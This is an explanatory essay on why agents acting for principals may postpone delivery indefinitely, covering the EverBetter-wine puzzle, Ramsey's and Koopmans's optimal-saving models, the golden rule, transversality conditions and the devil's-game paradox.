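# Agents that keep investing and never deliver benefits to their principals

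## What the problem is, and a simple example

An agent is a person, an organisation or a computer program that acts for someone else, called the principal. The principal might be a child with a trust fund, the members of a pension scheme or the inhabitants of a town. An agent that looks after resources for a principal can either invest them, so that there are more of them later, or deliver benefits that the principal can use. Investing helps the principal only if the agent later delivers. But if waiting always makes the later delivery larger, an agent that tries to do as much as possible for its principal may keep investing and never deliver anything.

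Researchers in several fields found this problem independently. Economists found it when they asked how much a society should save, and philosophers when they asked how to choose among infinitely many options. Computer scientists found it in the theory of reward-maximizing programs, and logicians when they asked when a reasoner may trust its own later conclusions.

How strongly an agent favours waiting depends on a few quantities. The return, r, is the yearly rate at which invested resources grow. At a return of 5%, 100 becomes 105 after a year. The horizon is how far ahead the agent counts benefits. A trustee who must wind up a trust in 2050 has a fixed horizon. A manager who always looks five years ahead has a moving horizon, which ends in 2032 when viewed from 2027 and in 2033 when viewed from 2028. An agent that counts benefits at every future date has an infinite horizon.

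Discounting means giving later benefits less weight. The pure discount rate, ρ, is the yearly rate at which an objective lowers the weight of a benefit merely because it comes later. If ρ is 3%, a benefit of 103 next year counts the same as 100 today. The hazard rate, α, is the yearly chance that the resources, the agent or the principal is lost before delivery. The two rates have much the same effect on a calculation. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, note that one can justify discounting by a constant factor at each step by supposing that the agent has a fixed chance of dying at each step and cares about nothing afterwards.

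### A fund with one delivery date

Suppose an agent manages a fund of 100 that grows by 5% a year. The agent can make only one payment, of the whole fund, at any date. There is no risk of loss and no discounting, and the principal (a town, say) will always be there to receive the money. If the agent delivers after t years, the principal receives 100 × 1.05ᵗ, which is about 163 after 10 years, 1,147 after 50 and 13,150 after 100.

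Each year of waiting adds 5%, so the principal gets more if the agent delivers in year 11 than in year 10, and the same is true of any other year and the one after it. Suppose the agent asks each year whether the principal would get more if it waited until the next. The correct answer is always yes, so the agent keeps waiting. It never delivers, and the principal gets nothing, which is worse than getting the original 100 on the first day.

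Each comparison in this reasoning is correct, but the agent compares delivering now with delivering next year, and by its own rule it will not deliver next year either. If it compared whole plans, it would see that never delivering is the worst plan. It would still not find a best plan, because for any delivery date, waiting one more year is better. Any agent that does deliver must therefore at some point reject a correct argument for waiting.

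The philosopher John Pollock posed the same puzzle in 1983 by asking when to drink a bottle of EverBetter Wine, which keeps improving forever. Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem* (2013) reprints the passage. Donors face a version of the puzzle when they choose between giving now and investing to give later.

### A maximum and a bound

A maximum is the highest value that some available option reaches. Among 3, 7 and 12, it is 12. An infinite set of options may have no maximum, either because the values rise past every limit, as the fund does, or because they get closer and closer to a limit without reaching it. For example, 1/2, 2/3, 3/4, 4/5 and so on all lie below 1, and none of them is the largest. The number 1 is their least upper bound, or supremum, but it is not a maximum. The instruction "take the option with the highest value" picks out an action only when there is a maximum.

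The difficulty does not depend on limitless wealth. The example so far assumed that each extra unit is worth as much to the principal as the one before. More realistically, an extra unit is worth less to someone who has already received a great deal. Economists call the speed of this fall curvature, θ, and a curvature of zero means no fall. Suppose that a delivery of size F is worth F/(F + 100), which rises with F but never reaches 1.

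| Year of delivery | Amount the principal receives | Value, F/(F + 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 163 | 0.62 |
| 50 | 1,147 | 0.92 |
| 100 | 13,150 | 0.992 |
| Never | 0 | 0 |

Each date is still slightly better than the one before it. Waiting from year 100 to year 101, for example, adds less than 0.0004. An agent that waits whenever waiting adds anything will therefore still wait for ever. But the value is above 0.99 by year 95, so an agent that accepts 99% of the bound now has a definite date on which to deliver. In the original example, no date comes close to the best in this sense, because waiting another 15 years always more than doubles the fund.

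The last row matters most in both versions. The value rises steadily as the delivery date moves later, but drops to zero at "never". The plan at the end of this improving series is therefore worse than the plans that lead up to it, though one might expect it to be at least as good.

No real fund grows forever, and if there is a last possible date for delivery, then a best plan exists. But if the fund keeps growing until that date, with no discounting and no risk of loss, the best plan is to wait until then to deliver, which may be too late to be of much use to anyone.

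### Four routes to non-delivery

An agent can arrive at non-delivery, or something close to it, by four routes.

1. No best plan exists. Every available plan is worse than some other plan, as with the fund, so an agent that keeps moving to a better plan never stops moving. The economist Tjalling Koopmans named one case "the paradox of the indefinitely postponed splurge", as Shiell (2005), in *Population, Impartiality and Sustainability in the Neoclassical Growth Model*, recounts.

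2. A best plan exists and the agent carries it out, but the plan delivers very little or very late. Hutter (2006), in *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, describes an agent that can collect a single reward, which is larger the longer it waits; if the agent has a known lifetime, its best plan is to collect in the very last cycle.

3. The agent replans with a moving horizon. At each date it has a best plan that includes delivery, but when the delivery date arrives the horizon has moved on and a later date looks better.

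4. The agent trusts a successor to deliver, where a successor is its own later self or a new agent that it builds to carry on its goal. If every successor reasons in the same way, none of them acts; logicians study the case with a button that each agent leaves for the next one to press.

Lattimore and Hutter give a simple example of the moving horizon. Their agent counts only the rewards of the present step and the next one. It can collect a reward now or move on and collect a larger one at the next step, so it moves on, intending to collect then. But at the next step it faces the same kind of choice and moves on again, so it never receives any reward. The agent lacks time consistency, the property of still wanting to carry out a plan it made earlier.

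The growing fund shows how this differs from having no best plan. Suppose the agent looks only one year ahead. In year 0 it compares 100 now with 105 in a year, so it plans to deliver in year 1. In year 1 it compares 105 now with about 110 in a year, so it plans to deliver in year 2 instead. The agent always has a finite set of options and a best one among them.

The distinction matters in practice because a fix for one route may not help with another. If someone could hold the one-year-ahead agent to its first plan, the principal would have 105 after a year. But this doesn't help when the plan is to deliver in year 500. If an agent has no best plan, it or someone else must first pick a delivery date to hold it to, even though a later date would be better by the agent's standards.

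### Procrastination, theft and slow investment

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) defines a dynamic choice problem as one in which a series of choices serves a person's concerns badly, although each choice seems well suited to them. Both the growing fund and everyday procrastination fit this definition, but they have different causes.

In the standard economic account, people procrastinate because they give extra weight to the present. O'Donoghue and Rabin, in *Doing It Now or Later* (1999), illustrate this with a choice between seven hours of unpleasant work on 1 April and eight hours on 15 April. In February, nearly everyone prefers the seven hours. When 1 April comes, most people are inclined to put the work off. In the simplest version of their model, a person multiplies everything that is not immediate by a factor β, which is below 1 for someone biased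 towards the present. In February both dates are distant, so the person compares 7β with 8β and picks the shorter job. On 1 April the person compares 7 with 8β, and prefers to wait if β is below 7/8.

The delay leaves this person worse off, and in February they would have agreed. The agent with the fund, however, gives the present no extra weight (its β is 1), and each delay adds 5% to what the principal could receive. Its ranking of any two delivery dates stays the same over time. So the usual advice to procrastinators, to care more about the future, would not help it.

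Present bias can even push in the opposite direction. The encyclopedia describes someone who plans to save for retirement but, at each chance to save, spends the money on another trivial indulgence, and so invests too little. O'Donoghue and Rabin likewise find that present-biased people tend to act too soon when an activity's reward is immediate and its downsides come later. If an agent experienced delivery as the reward, present bias would pull it towards handing the money over early.

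Procrastinators still resemble these agents in what they believe about tomorrow. O'Donoghue and Rabin call people naive when they do not foresee their own future lapses, and show that such people can repeatedly put off an unpleasant task because they wrongly believe they will do it the next day. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz's *Rational procrastination* gives an example of this kind, Professor Procrastinate, who values current pleasure above future pleasure. The professor spends the morning on a computer game and leaves an overdue phone call to his afternoon self, who leaves it to the next morning. An agent with a moving horizon, or with too much trust in its successors, makes a similar mistake about who will act, but without the craving for present pleasure. Unlike the fund, the people in O'Donoghue and Rabin's model face a last period in which they must do the task if it is still undone,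 so they can be very late but cannot fail altogether.

Theft is easier to distinguish from this problem. An agent that spends the fund on itself has a goal that conflicts with the principal's interests. The agent in the example wants only for the principal to get as much as possible. Every unit is still in the fund, and an auditor would find the accounts in order and the balance higher than the year before. A principal who receives nothing may well suspect embezzlement, and a dishonest manager could use "it is still growing" as an excuse. But this agent keeps waiting because it sincerely cares how large the eventual benefit is, so the measures that deter theft, such as audits, penalties and choosing agents who sincerely care about the principal, would not change its behaviour.

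Investing for a very long time is not in itself a failure either. Benjamin Franklin, who died in 1790, left £1,000 to the inhabitants of Boston. Swett's *Guide to the Franklin Fund records* sets out the terms. The managers were to lend the money at interest to young married tradesmen. Franklin calculated that the fund would reach £131,000 after a hundred years, the same growth as in the example where a fund of 100 reaches about 13,150. The managers were then to spend £100,000 on public works and lend out the remaining £31,000 for a second century. By the end of that century the fund would hold £4,061,000, which the town and the state government were to divide. Franklin planned no further, "not presuming to carry my views farther."

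Delivery came late, for reasons unrelated to growth. A lawsuit by Franklin's heirs in 1891 delayed the division. In 1894 the city treasurer received $329,300 from the fund for a new institute, but the money sat in the treasury while the city and the courts worked out who the lawful managers were. The building opened in September 1908 as a technical school. Franklin left a matching sum to Philadelphia. The Franklin Institute, a science museum, received a second gift of $850,000 from the bequest two hundred years after his death, according to its *Benjamin Franklin’s Donor Story*.

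In 1890, the argument for letting Franklin's fund grow for one more year was as good as it had been in 1790. The fund's managers did not have to decide whether to wait, because his will had already set the date for paying out money.

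## How much an optimal saver delivers: Ramsey's growth model

The fund in the first example could pay out only once. Most agents that manage resources can deliver something every year and invest the rest, so they have to decide how much to deliver each year. Ramsey (1928), in *A Mathematical Theory of Saving*, worked out how much of its income a nation should save. The nation here is both agent and principal, and it delivers what it consumes. Attanasio, in *Frank Ramsey's A Mathematical Theory of Saving*, notes that Ramsey's article already contained the main ideas of the theory of optimal growth that David Cass and Tjalling Koopmans developed in the 1960s.

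Ramsey gave benefits at every date the same weight, a pure discount rate of zero. He called discounting later enjoyments "ethically indefensible" and blamed it on a weak imagination. He also assumed that the community lasts for ever, that no later generation selfishly spends the savings, and that no disaster sweeps them away. He named wars and earthquakes as the most serious factor he had left out. These assumptions all favour waiting, yet the nation in his solution still consumes part of its income every year.

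### Bliss

If the future is infinite and later years count as much as earlier ones, many different plans give infinite total enjoyment, so their totals can't be used to rank them. Ramsey therefore added up how far enjoyment falls short of bliss, B, which he defined as the highest rate of enjoyment that the community can reach or approach. The community reaches bliss if more capital would no longer add to its income or leisure, or if people already have everything they could enjoy. Enjoyment might also keep rising towards bliss without ever reaching it. Ramsey dismissed the possibility of enjoyment rising without limit because he thought economic causes alone could produce only a finite amount.

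If U(c) is the enjoyment from consuming c in a year, that year falls short of bliss by B − U(c). The best plan minimizes the sum of these shortfalls over all time. (Ramsey also subtracted the burden of labour, omitted here.) The nation has to invest, because the sum can be finite only if it reaches bliss or approaches it quickly enough. It also has to deliver, because a nation that consumed nothing would fall short by the full amount every year. In the single-payment example, by contrast, a year without delivery did not harm the principal.

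HET Website's *The Ramsey Exercise* describes the problem as a balance between reaching bliss sooner and limiting the sacrifices of early generations. It also cautions that Ramsey's device of summing shortfalls from bliss may not always work. For example, if every available plan approaches bliss too slowly, that sum is infinite too.

### The saving rule

Ramsey proved that on the best plan, at every date,

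saving × U′(c) = B − U(c).

Here U′(c) is the marginal utility of consumption, the value of one extra unit consumed. The economist John Maynard Keynes showed Ramsey a shorter way to derive the rule. Suppose the nation is saving 100 a year and considers consuming one unit more. It would gain U′(c), but it would need an extra hundredth of a year to build up the same capital, so it would reach bliss a hundredth of a year later. It would spend that extra time at its present level of enjoyment instead of at bliss, and so lose (B − U(c))/100. If the gain is larger than the loss, the nation should consume more, and if it is smaller, the nation should save more. On the best plan the two are equal, and multiplying both by 100 gives the rule.

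Ramsey illustrated the rule with a family whose income is £500 a year. On his scale, bliss is worth 8 and spending £200 a year is worth 3, so the family is 5 short of bliss if it spends £200. At that level, an extra pound of spending is worth about 1/60. The family saves the other £300, and 300 × 1/60 is 5, as the rule requires. Ramsey conceded that this was far more than anyone would normally suggest saving.

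The arithmetic is simpler with U(c) = −1/c. Utility is negative but rises towards zero as consumption grows, so bliss is zero. The shortfall from bliss is 1/c and marginal utility is 1/c². The rule becomes saving/c² = 1/c, so saving equals c. The nation saves half its income, whatever the return on its investments.

To check this, suppose that a fund of 100 earns 5% a year and the agent delivers a fixed share m of it each year. Delivery starts at 100m and grows at 5% − m a year, and the shortfalls add up to 1/(100 × m × (0.05 − m)). The smallest total is 16, which comes from delivering 2.5% a year, half the fund's income. Delivering either 1% or 4% gives 25. Delivering 0.1% gives about 204, so plans that deliver very little are among the worst.

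How soon delivery starts depends on how much the first units are worth. Suppose a yearly delivery of c is worth c/(c + 100), the formula used earlier for a single payment. Bliss is then 1, and the rule gives saving = c + 100. This is at least 100 a year, so the agent delivers nothing until its income exceeds 100. A fund of 100 that earns 5% has an income of 5 and needs about 60 years to reach an income of 100. From then on, the agent delivers half of any income above 100. It can wait this long because the first unit is worth only about 1/100, whereas with −1/c, delivering nothing is infinitely bad, so the agent starts at once.

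### A fund with a constant return

Economists usually study the problem with value functions whose curvature is set by a single number, θ. A delivery of c in a period has the value c^(1−θ)/(1−θ), or the logarithm of c if θ is 1. If θ is 2, for example, the value is −1/c. A 1% rise in delivery lowers the value of an extra unit by about θ%. Wealth W earns the return r whatever its size, and the agent discounts later value at the rate ρ.

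One can find the best plan in two steps. First, suppose the agent moves one unit of delivery from this year to the next. The unit grows by r. It also loses weight at the rate ρ and, if delivery is growing at a rate g, it goes to a principal who already has more, which lowers its value by about θg. On the best plan the agent cannot gain by moving units in either direction, so r = ρ + θg. Delivery therefore grows at the rate

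g = (r − ρ)/θ.

Second, if delivery is to keep growing at this rate as a constant share of wealth, wealth has to grow at the same rate. Wealth grows at r minus the share delivered, so that share is r − g, which works out as

share of wealth delivered each year = (ρ − (1 − θ)r)/θ.

The table applies the two formulas to a return of 5%.

| Curvature θ | Pure discount rate ρ | Growth of delivery | Share of wealth delivered each year |
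|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 1.25% | 3.75% |
| 2 | 0 | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| 1.1 | 0 | 4.5% | 0.45% |
| 1 | 1% | 4% | 1% |
| 1 | 0 | 5% | 0 (no optimum) |
| 0.5 | 3% | 4% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 1% | 8% | −3% (no optimum) |

An agent that doesn't discount the future cares about a benefit in a thousand years as much as one today, but it still delivers steadily if curvature (θ) is high enough. At a θ of 2, it delivers 2.5% of the fund in the first year, because the principal will be much richer later and an extra unit does more good now. The share shrinks as curvature falls, to under half a percent at a θ of 1.1 and zero at 1. At a θ of 1, the value of delivery also stops having an upper limit, which is the case Ramsey had ruled out.

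In the last row, the first formula requires delivery to grow by 8% a year. The fund cannot support this, however little the agent delivers at first, because it grows by at most 5% a year even if the agent delivers nothing. If the agent instead delivers a fixed 2% of the fund each year, the fund and the deliveries grow by 3%. With a θ of 0.5, the value of each year's delivery grows by half that rate, 1.5%, and discounting takes away only 1%. Each year therefore adds more to the total than the year before, and the total is infinite. An agent that delivers 1% a year starts with less, but its running total overtakes the other one after about 121 years. A plan that delivers 0.5% eventually overtakes that one, and the same happens with each smaller share above zero. A share of zero is the worst plan of all, as it was with the single payment.

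A higher return can also raise or lower the share delivered, depending on curvature. It increases the gain from waiting, but it also makes the principal richer later and so less in need of that gain. If θ is 2 and ρ is zero, raising the return from 5% to 6% raises the share delivered from 2.5% to 3%. If θ is 0.5 and ρ is 3%, the same change lowers it from 1% to zero, so better investment opportunities can stop delivery altogether when curvature is below 1.

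This was a practical issue in the dispute over the Stern Review, the British government's 2006 report on the economics of climate change. Econlib (2006) quotes a calculation by the economist Partha Dasgupta, who used the review's discount rate of 0.1% a year and its curvature of 1, and assumed a return of 4%. Under these assumptions, the current generation should save 97.5% of its income. The formulas above give the same answer. The agent delivers 0.1% of its wealth each year from an income of 4% of its wealth, so it consumes one fortieth of its income. With a curvature of 2, it would save just under half of its income.

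Dasgupta (2006) explains that the two numbers express different ethical judgements. The discount rate is how much less we count the well-being of future generations merely because they live later. Curvature reflects how we weigh the well-being of different people, regardless of when they live. Someone who gives future generations equal weight can still favour the poor, who in a growing economy are mostly the people alive now.

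### Wealth that is never used

The second step of the derivation assumed that delivery is a constant share of wealth. Without this assumption, the first step would allow plans in which part of the fund is never used. If a fund of 100 has a return of 5%, θ is 2 and there is no discounting, the best plan delivers 2.5 in the first year and 2.5% more each year after that. An agent could instead start with 2 and raise it at the same rate. It would still gain nothing by moving a unit from one year to the next, but 80 would have been enough to pay for all these deliveries. The other 20 grows at 5% for ever, and nobody receives any of it. After a hundred years it makes up about three quarters of the fund.

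Economists exclude such plans with a transversality condition. *Transversality Conditions and Dynamic Economic Behavior* (Kamihigashi, 2006) explains it by starting from a plan with a last period. In that period the agent should save nothing, unless saving means giving up nothing of value. If there is no last period, the corresponding condition is that the present value of the remaining wealth shrinks to zero over time. Comparing neighbouring years detects mistakes that the agent could correct by departing from its plan for a while and then returning to it. Some mistakes, such as leaving the 20 unused, can be corrected only by departing from the plan permanently, and the transversality condition rules these out.

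The condition allows wealth to keep growing. On the best plan here, the fund grows by 2.5% a year without limit, but the present value of its future balance shrinks towards zero, because at a 5% return ever smaller amounts today would be enough to produce that balance. On the plan that starts with 2, the unused part always has a present value of 20. Both agents have a fund that grows every year and a principal who receives more every year, so an observer has to compare the deliveries with what the fund could support to see that only one of the plans wastes money.

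The condition also doesn't create a best plan where none exists. It is easy to confuse with lenders' rule against letting a debt grow forever. Kamihigashi points out that the two work in opposite directions, since the lenders' rule prevents too much debt and the condition prevents too much wealth.

### The golden rule

So far, each unit of capital has earned the same return, regardless of how much capital there was. In most economies, each extra unit of capital adds less to output than the last, and all capital wears out and needs replacing. *Necessary Conditions for Infinite Horizon Optimal Control Problems Revisited* (Belyakov, 2015) uses an example in which capital K produces K^0.4 a year and 5% of the capital wears out annually. If the economy keeps its capital constant, it can consume whatever output is left after replacing the worn-out capital.

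| Capital held constant | Yearly output | Yearly replacement | Left to consume |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.51 | 0.50 | 2.01 |
| 32 | 4.00 | 1.60 | 2.40 |
| 60 | 5.14 | 3.00 | 2.14 |
| 100 | 6.31 | 5.00 | 1.31 |
| 147 | 7.37 | 7.37 | 0 |

Consumption is highest when capital is 32. Economists call this level the golden rule, after the rule of treating others as you would like to be treated. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Edmund Phelps's Contributions to Macroeconomics* (2006) credits the best-known version to a 1961 article by Phelps, but notes that Maurice Allais had an earlier one. At the golden rule, the return on capital after wear equals the growth rate of the economy, which is zero in this example. The share of output saved also equals the share of income that goes to the owners of capital, and both are 40% here.

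In the last row of the table, replacing worn-out capital takes up everything the economy produces, leaving nothing for consumption. Koopmans describes the same extreme in *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning*. An agent that measured its success by the size of its capital stock would end up there, maintaining the largest stock it could and delivering nothing to its principal.

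An economy can waste resources without going that far. By the Phelps–Koopmans theorem, if capital stays above the golden rule by at least some fixed amount from a certain date on, another plan gives at least as much consumption at every date and more at some date. *Inefficiency and the Golden Rule* (Mitra and Ray, 2012) reports that Phelps conjectured this in 1962 and published Koopmans's proof in 1965.

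If an economy that holds its capital at 100 lowers the stock to 60 and keeps it there, people can consume the 40 units at once and then 2.14 a year instead of 1.31, so every generation gains. This argument does not depend on the discount rate or the curvature, and it does not weigh one generation against another, so even an extremely patient agent has no reason to keep capital at 100. The argument fails below the golden rule, because having more capital later requires consuming less now.

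The theorem depends on diminishing returns. Mitra and Ray prove that it fails if more capital would again raise the amount left to consume at some point between the golden rule and the largest sustainable stock. It also does not apply to the constant-return fund, which has no golden rule because a larger fund can always support larger deliveries. An agent that never delivers anything from such a fund is wasteful, since any delivery would be an improvement. But efficiency in this sense is a weak requirement. Mitra and Ray note that consuming the entire capital stock on the first day also meets it, because every other plan gives less on that day.

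Diminishing returns can also give a patient agent a best plan that it would otherwise lack. Koopmans added up shortfalls from the golden rule instead of from Ramsey's bliss, and showed that without discounting there is exactly one best plan, along which capital and consumption move steadily towards the golden rule. This holds if the objective counts consumption per person. Koopmans found that further delay always increases utility if the objective also gives weight to the size of a growing population. Belyakov draws the paths for an agent with a curvature of 0.5 and a discount rate of zero. This agent would have no best plan under a constant return of 5%, but in Belyakov's economy it builds up capital to 32 and then consumes 2.4 a year for ever.

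Belyakov shows that the usual transversality conditions fail in this case. Capital stays at 32 and an extra unit of it never loses its value, so the value of the remaining capital does not shrink to zero. That capital still supports consumption in every later year. The comparison between neighbouring years also permits paths on which capital rises to about 147 and consumption falls to zero. Belyakov rules these out with a different condition, which selects the path that allows more consumption at the same level of capital.

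Discounting lowers the final level of capital. Ray (2010) explains in *The Phelps–Koopmans theorem and potential optimality* that optimal plans with discounting settle below the golden rule when returns and marginal utility both diminish, so capital above the golden rule is a concern mainly for planners who do not discount. The difference can be small. At a discount rate of 1%, Belyakov's economy would settle at a capital of about 24 and a consumption of 2.36.

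Smith's *Stern, Climate Policy and Saving Rates* examines what the Stern Review's numbers imply for saving in standard growth theory and in a climate policy model built on it. Dasgupta's 97.5% relies on a return that stays at 4% however much the nation invests. With the same 0.1% discount rate, Belyakov's economy would in the long run save about 39% of its output, including what it needs to replace worn-out capital. That is still high, but it leaves most of the output for people to use. How far an extremely patient agent neglects delivery therefore depends heavily on whether its investments keep earning the same return as they grow.

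### A ceiling on capital

Returns might also stay constant until growth reaches a physical limit, such as the amount of land or raw materials. Camacho, Ruan and Zou (2025), in *Limited factors and why optimal growth has led to destruction*, solve the constant-return model with a ceiling on capital, assuming a curvature between 0 and 1. They find that a best plan exists for every positive discount rate, whereas without the ceiling one exists only if ρ is greater than (1 − θ)r, which is the condition for the delivery share to be positive.

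If the discount rate is below the return, the planner invests until capital reaches the ceiling, which takes a finite time. From then on it consumes the whole return every year and keeps capital constant. Consumption is positive from the start and grows at the familiar rate of (r − ρ)/θ until capital reaches the ceiling. (If the discount rate is above the return, capital and consumption both decline instead.)

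The last row of the earlier table (curvature 0.5, discount rate 1%, return 5%) now has a solution. The results below use Camacho and colleagues' formulas for a fund that starts at 100.

| Ceiling on the fund | Delivery per year at the start | Years until the fund reaches the ceiling | Delivery per year afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.31 | 64 | 50 |
| 10,000 | 0.07 | 111 | 500 |
| 100,000 | 0.02 | 158 | 5,000 |

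The ceiling guarantees that large deliveries eventually begin, but people alive at the start receive little of them. Each time the ceiling rises tenfold, large deliveries begin almost fifty years later and the first delivery shrinks by about three quarters. With no ceiling, large deliveries never begin and the first delivery falls to zero. How much such an agent delivers today therefore depends on how large it expects its fund could become. If it learns that the limit is higher than it thought, it will cut its deliveries and go back to investing.

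## When every delivery date is beaten by a later one

A fund with a constant return can have no best plan if curvature is low. Diminishing returns or a ceiling on capital can restore one, but not always. In *On the concept of optimal economic growth*, Koopmans (1965) tested several ethical principles on a simple model of an economy with diminishing returns. He found that no best plan exists if the planner gives every person equal weight and the population never stops growing.

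### The postponed splurge

In Koopmans's model, the population grows forever at a steady rate. The planner does not discount future benefits, but must still choose how to weight them. It can add up the average person's utility in each year, which gives every year equal weight regardless of population, or it can first multiply each year's average by the population, which gives every person equal weight.

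If the planner counts years equally, a best plan exists. It leads to the golden rule, where the return on capital equals the growth rate of the population. Suppose both are 1% a year and the economy has 100 people. If each person gives up one unit of consumption, the planner can invest 100 units, which grow to about 200 in 70 years. By then there are about 200 people, so each can have one extra unit. Consumption per person falls by one unit now and rises by one unit later, so the planner has no reason to invest more.

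If the planner counts people equally, the same change is a clear improvement, because 100 people give up a unit and 200 people receive one. If the planner waits 140 years, 400 people receive one, and after 210 years 800 people do. Koopmans concluded that delaying the payout further always increases utility, so the planner postpones it indefinitely. He also proved that the totals have no upper limit. For any number, some plan has a total (measured from the golden rule) that eventually passes that number and stays above it.

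Ramsey's assumption that enjoyment has an upper limit does not help here, because Shiell's proof already assumes such a limit on each person's utility. The limit caps what one person can gain from a splurge, but the planner can always benefit more people by waiting.

Weighting each year by a population that grows at 1% has the same effect as a discount rate of minus 1% on the average person's utility. Koopmans found that zero is the lowest rate at which a best plan exists in his model, so giving even partial weight to population leaves no best plan. A planner who weights by population therefore has to discount each person's utility at the population's growth rate or more. With 1% growth, a person living 70 years from now would then count at most half as much as a person living today. Koopmans saw no way to give equal weight to everyone in an endlessly growing population, and suggested that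 the open-ended future "imposes mathematical limits on the autonomy of ethical thought".

With the constant-return fund, the agent can have a best plan if the town grows slowly enough. With a return of 5%, a curvature of 2 and no discounting, the agent delivers 2.5% of the fund each year to a town of constant size. If the town grows and the agent counts residents equally, the share becomes r − r/θ − n, where n is the town's growth rate. The agent delivers 1.5% if the town grows by 1% a year and 0.5% if it grows by 2%, and it has no best plan if the town grows by 2.5% or more. In Koopmans's economy, the agent has no best plan however slowly the population grows, because investment pushes the return down until it equals n. The formula then gives a share of −n/θ, which is negative.

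No real population can grow forever. One growing at 1% a year would be about 21,000 times as large after a thousand years. Koopmans traced the difficulty to endless growth, and noted that Ramsey had found a solution for a population of constant size.

### Longer and longer horizons

In the discussion after the paper, the economist Franklin Fisher said he would rather give up the infinite horizon than the ethical principle, since economists had adopted infinite horizons mainly for convenience. Koopmans replied that a finite horizon leads to similar, though milder, problems.

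The fund shows what he meant. With a return of 5%, a curvature of 0.5 and no discounting, a best plan exists once the agent must pay out everything by a final date. Under that plan, delivery grows by 10% a year, and the agent sets the first delivery so that the fund runs out exactly on the final date.

| Years until the final date | Delivery per year at the start | Delivery in year 20 | Delivery per year at the end |
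|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2.0 | 14.8 | 24 |
| 50 | 0.45 | 3.3 | 66 |
| 100 | 0.034 | 0.25 | 750 |
| 200 | 0.0002 | 0.002 | 110,000 |

Each plan is best for its horizon. But as the horizon lengthens, the amount delivered in any given year, such as year 20, shrinks towards zero, so the plans approach one that never delivers anything.

Chakravarty (1960), in *On the Existence of an Optimum Savings Program*, found the same pattern in a model of saving by the economist Jan Tinbergen, who had concluded that a nation should consume only the subsistence minimum forever. Tinbergen reasoned that a unit saved is always worth more than a unit consumed because it yields extra output over an infinite future. Chakravarty pointed out that this plan gives the lowest possible total utility, because people never consume more than the minimum. Magill (1981), in *On a Class of Variational Problems Arising in Mathematical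 Economics*, derived the same limit in a more general model and called it "the worst possible path". He warned that planning over ever longer horizons would lead people to accumulate capital for nothing.

Shiell uses finite horizons to prove Koopmans's result. If the economy starts with little capital and the horizon is long, the best plan builds up capital and then consumes it in a final splurge, using up the last unit on the last day. A longer horizon lowers consumption at the start, raises the peak of capital and enlarges the splurge. In the limit, people save everything, and capital settles at the level where equipping new workers takes up all output. Consumption per head would stop growing once the return on capital had fallen to the population's growth rate if the planner counted years equally. If it counts people equally, consumption keeps growing as long as extra capital produces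 anything, so the plan has no level at which to settle.

A final date therefore helps only if there is a good reason for choosing that date. Chakravarty objected that the solution depends heavily on which date the planner chooses and how it values the capital left at the end. To value that capital, the planner has to consider what happens afterwards, which brings back the problem of an endless future. Chakravarty mentions one economist who did have a reason, Roy Harrod, who assumed that an atomic explosion would end the world at some distant date and wrote that "the Explosion would take the place of Bliss" in setting the rate of saving.

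### When a best plan must exist

A standard theorem in mathematics guarantees that a best plan exists if the set of plans is compact and the objective is continuous.

A set of plans is compact if every infinite sequence of plans in the set has a subsequence that converges to a plan in the set. An objective is continuous if plans that are close together have values that are close together. The meaning of "close" depends on the problem. For plans with no last date, a natural choice is to call two plans close if they agree from now until some very distant date. Continuity then requires that events far enough in the future make arbitrarily little difference to a plan's value.

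The growing fund can have a compact set of plans or a continuous objective, but not both. The plans "deliver in year 10", "deliver in year 100" and "deliver in year 1,000" match "never deliver" for longer and longer, so the sequence converges to it. If the set includes "never deliver", it is compact, but the objective is not continuous because the value rises along the sequence and drops to zero at the limit. Without "never deliver", the drop disappears, but the set is not compact because the sequence converges to a plan outside it. Limiting the value of a delivery to F/(F + 100) does not change this.

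If the agent discounts that value by 1% a year, the drop disappears, because the value of a very late delivery then shrinks towards zero, which is also the value of never delivering. Both conditions hold, and the best date is year 28.

Magill shows that the theorem needs only the part of continuity that rules out sudden drops, which he interprets economically as impatience. Suppose plan A is worse than plan B, and someone improves A from a certain date onwards. An objective shows impatience if the improved A is still worse than B when that date is late enough. The fund's objective fails this test, because "never deliver" is worse than "deliver today", but adding a single delivery, however late, makes it better than "deliver today". For an economy with a highest possible growth rate, Magill's condition requires impatience to exceed that rate. With a constant return, this means ρ + θr > r,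 which is also the condition under which the constant-return fund delivered a positive share.

The two conditions guarantee a best plan, but a best plan can also exist without them. Koopmans's planner who counts years equally has a best plan despite having no impatience. In *Treating the Future Equally*, Cai and Nitta identify two conditions under which the finite-horizon plans of an undiscounted model converge to a best plan for the infinite horizon. A planner in such a model can safely use longer and longer horizons, whereas in Koopmans's weighted case the same method leads to saving everything.

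### Wine, the devil and purgatory

Philosophers have studied the same structure in stories that leave out the economics, and these stories show that the problem arises from few assumptions. In Pollock's puzzle about EverBetter Wine, as with the single-payment fund, the agent loses nothing by waiting.

In other stories, waiting is unpleasant. Futility Closet's *The Devil's Game* (2012) describes a puzzle that Edward Gracely published in 1988. Ms C is in hell, and the devil offers her a game of chance for infinite joy. Her chance of winning improves with each day she waits. At one point, another day adds only about 0.000007 to her chance. But 0.000007 times an infinite benefit is still infinite, while another day in hell causes her only a finite amount of pain. So she should apparently wait another day, and the same reasoning applies every day.

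Marginal Revolution's *Choice theory and the devil* (2003) gives a version with coins. The devil tosses one coin on the first day, two on the second, three on the third and so on, and the player goes free if any coin lands heads. The chance of freedom is 1/2 on the first day, 3/4 on the second and more than 99.9% on the tenth. By the twentieth day the chance of failure is below one in a million, but waiting one more day still halves it.

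There is no best date here because the prize is infinite. Suppose instead that escaping is worth as much as avoiding a million days of torment. Waiting from the eighteenth day to the nineteenth is then worthwhile, because it adds about 1.9 days' worth of benefit for one day of torment. Waiting from the nineteenth to the twentieth adds only 0.95 days' worth, so the player should play on the nineteenth day.

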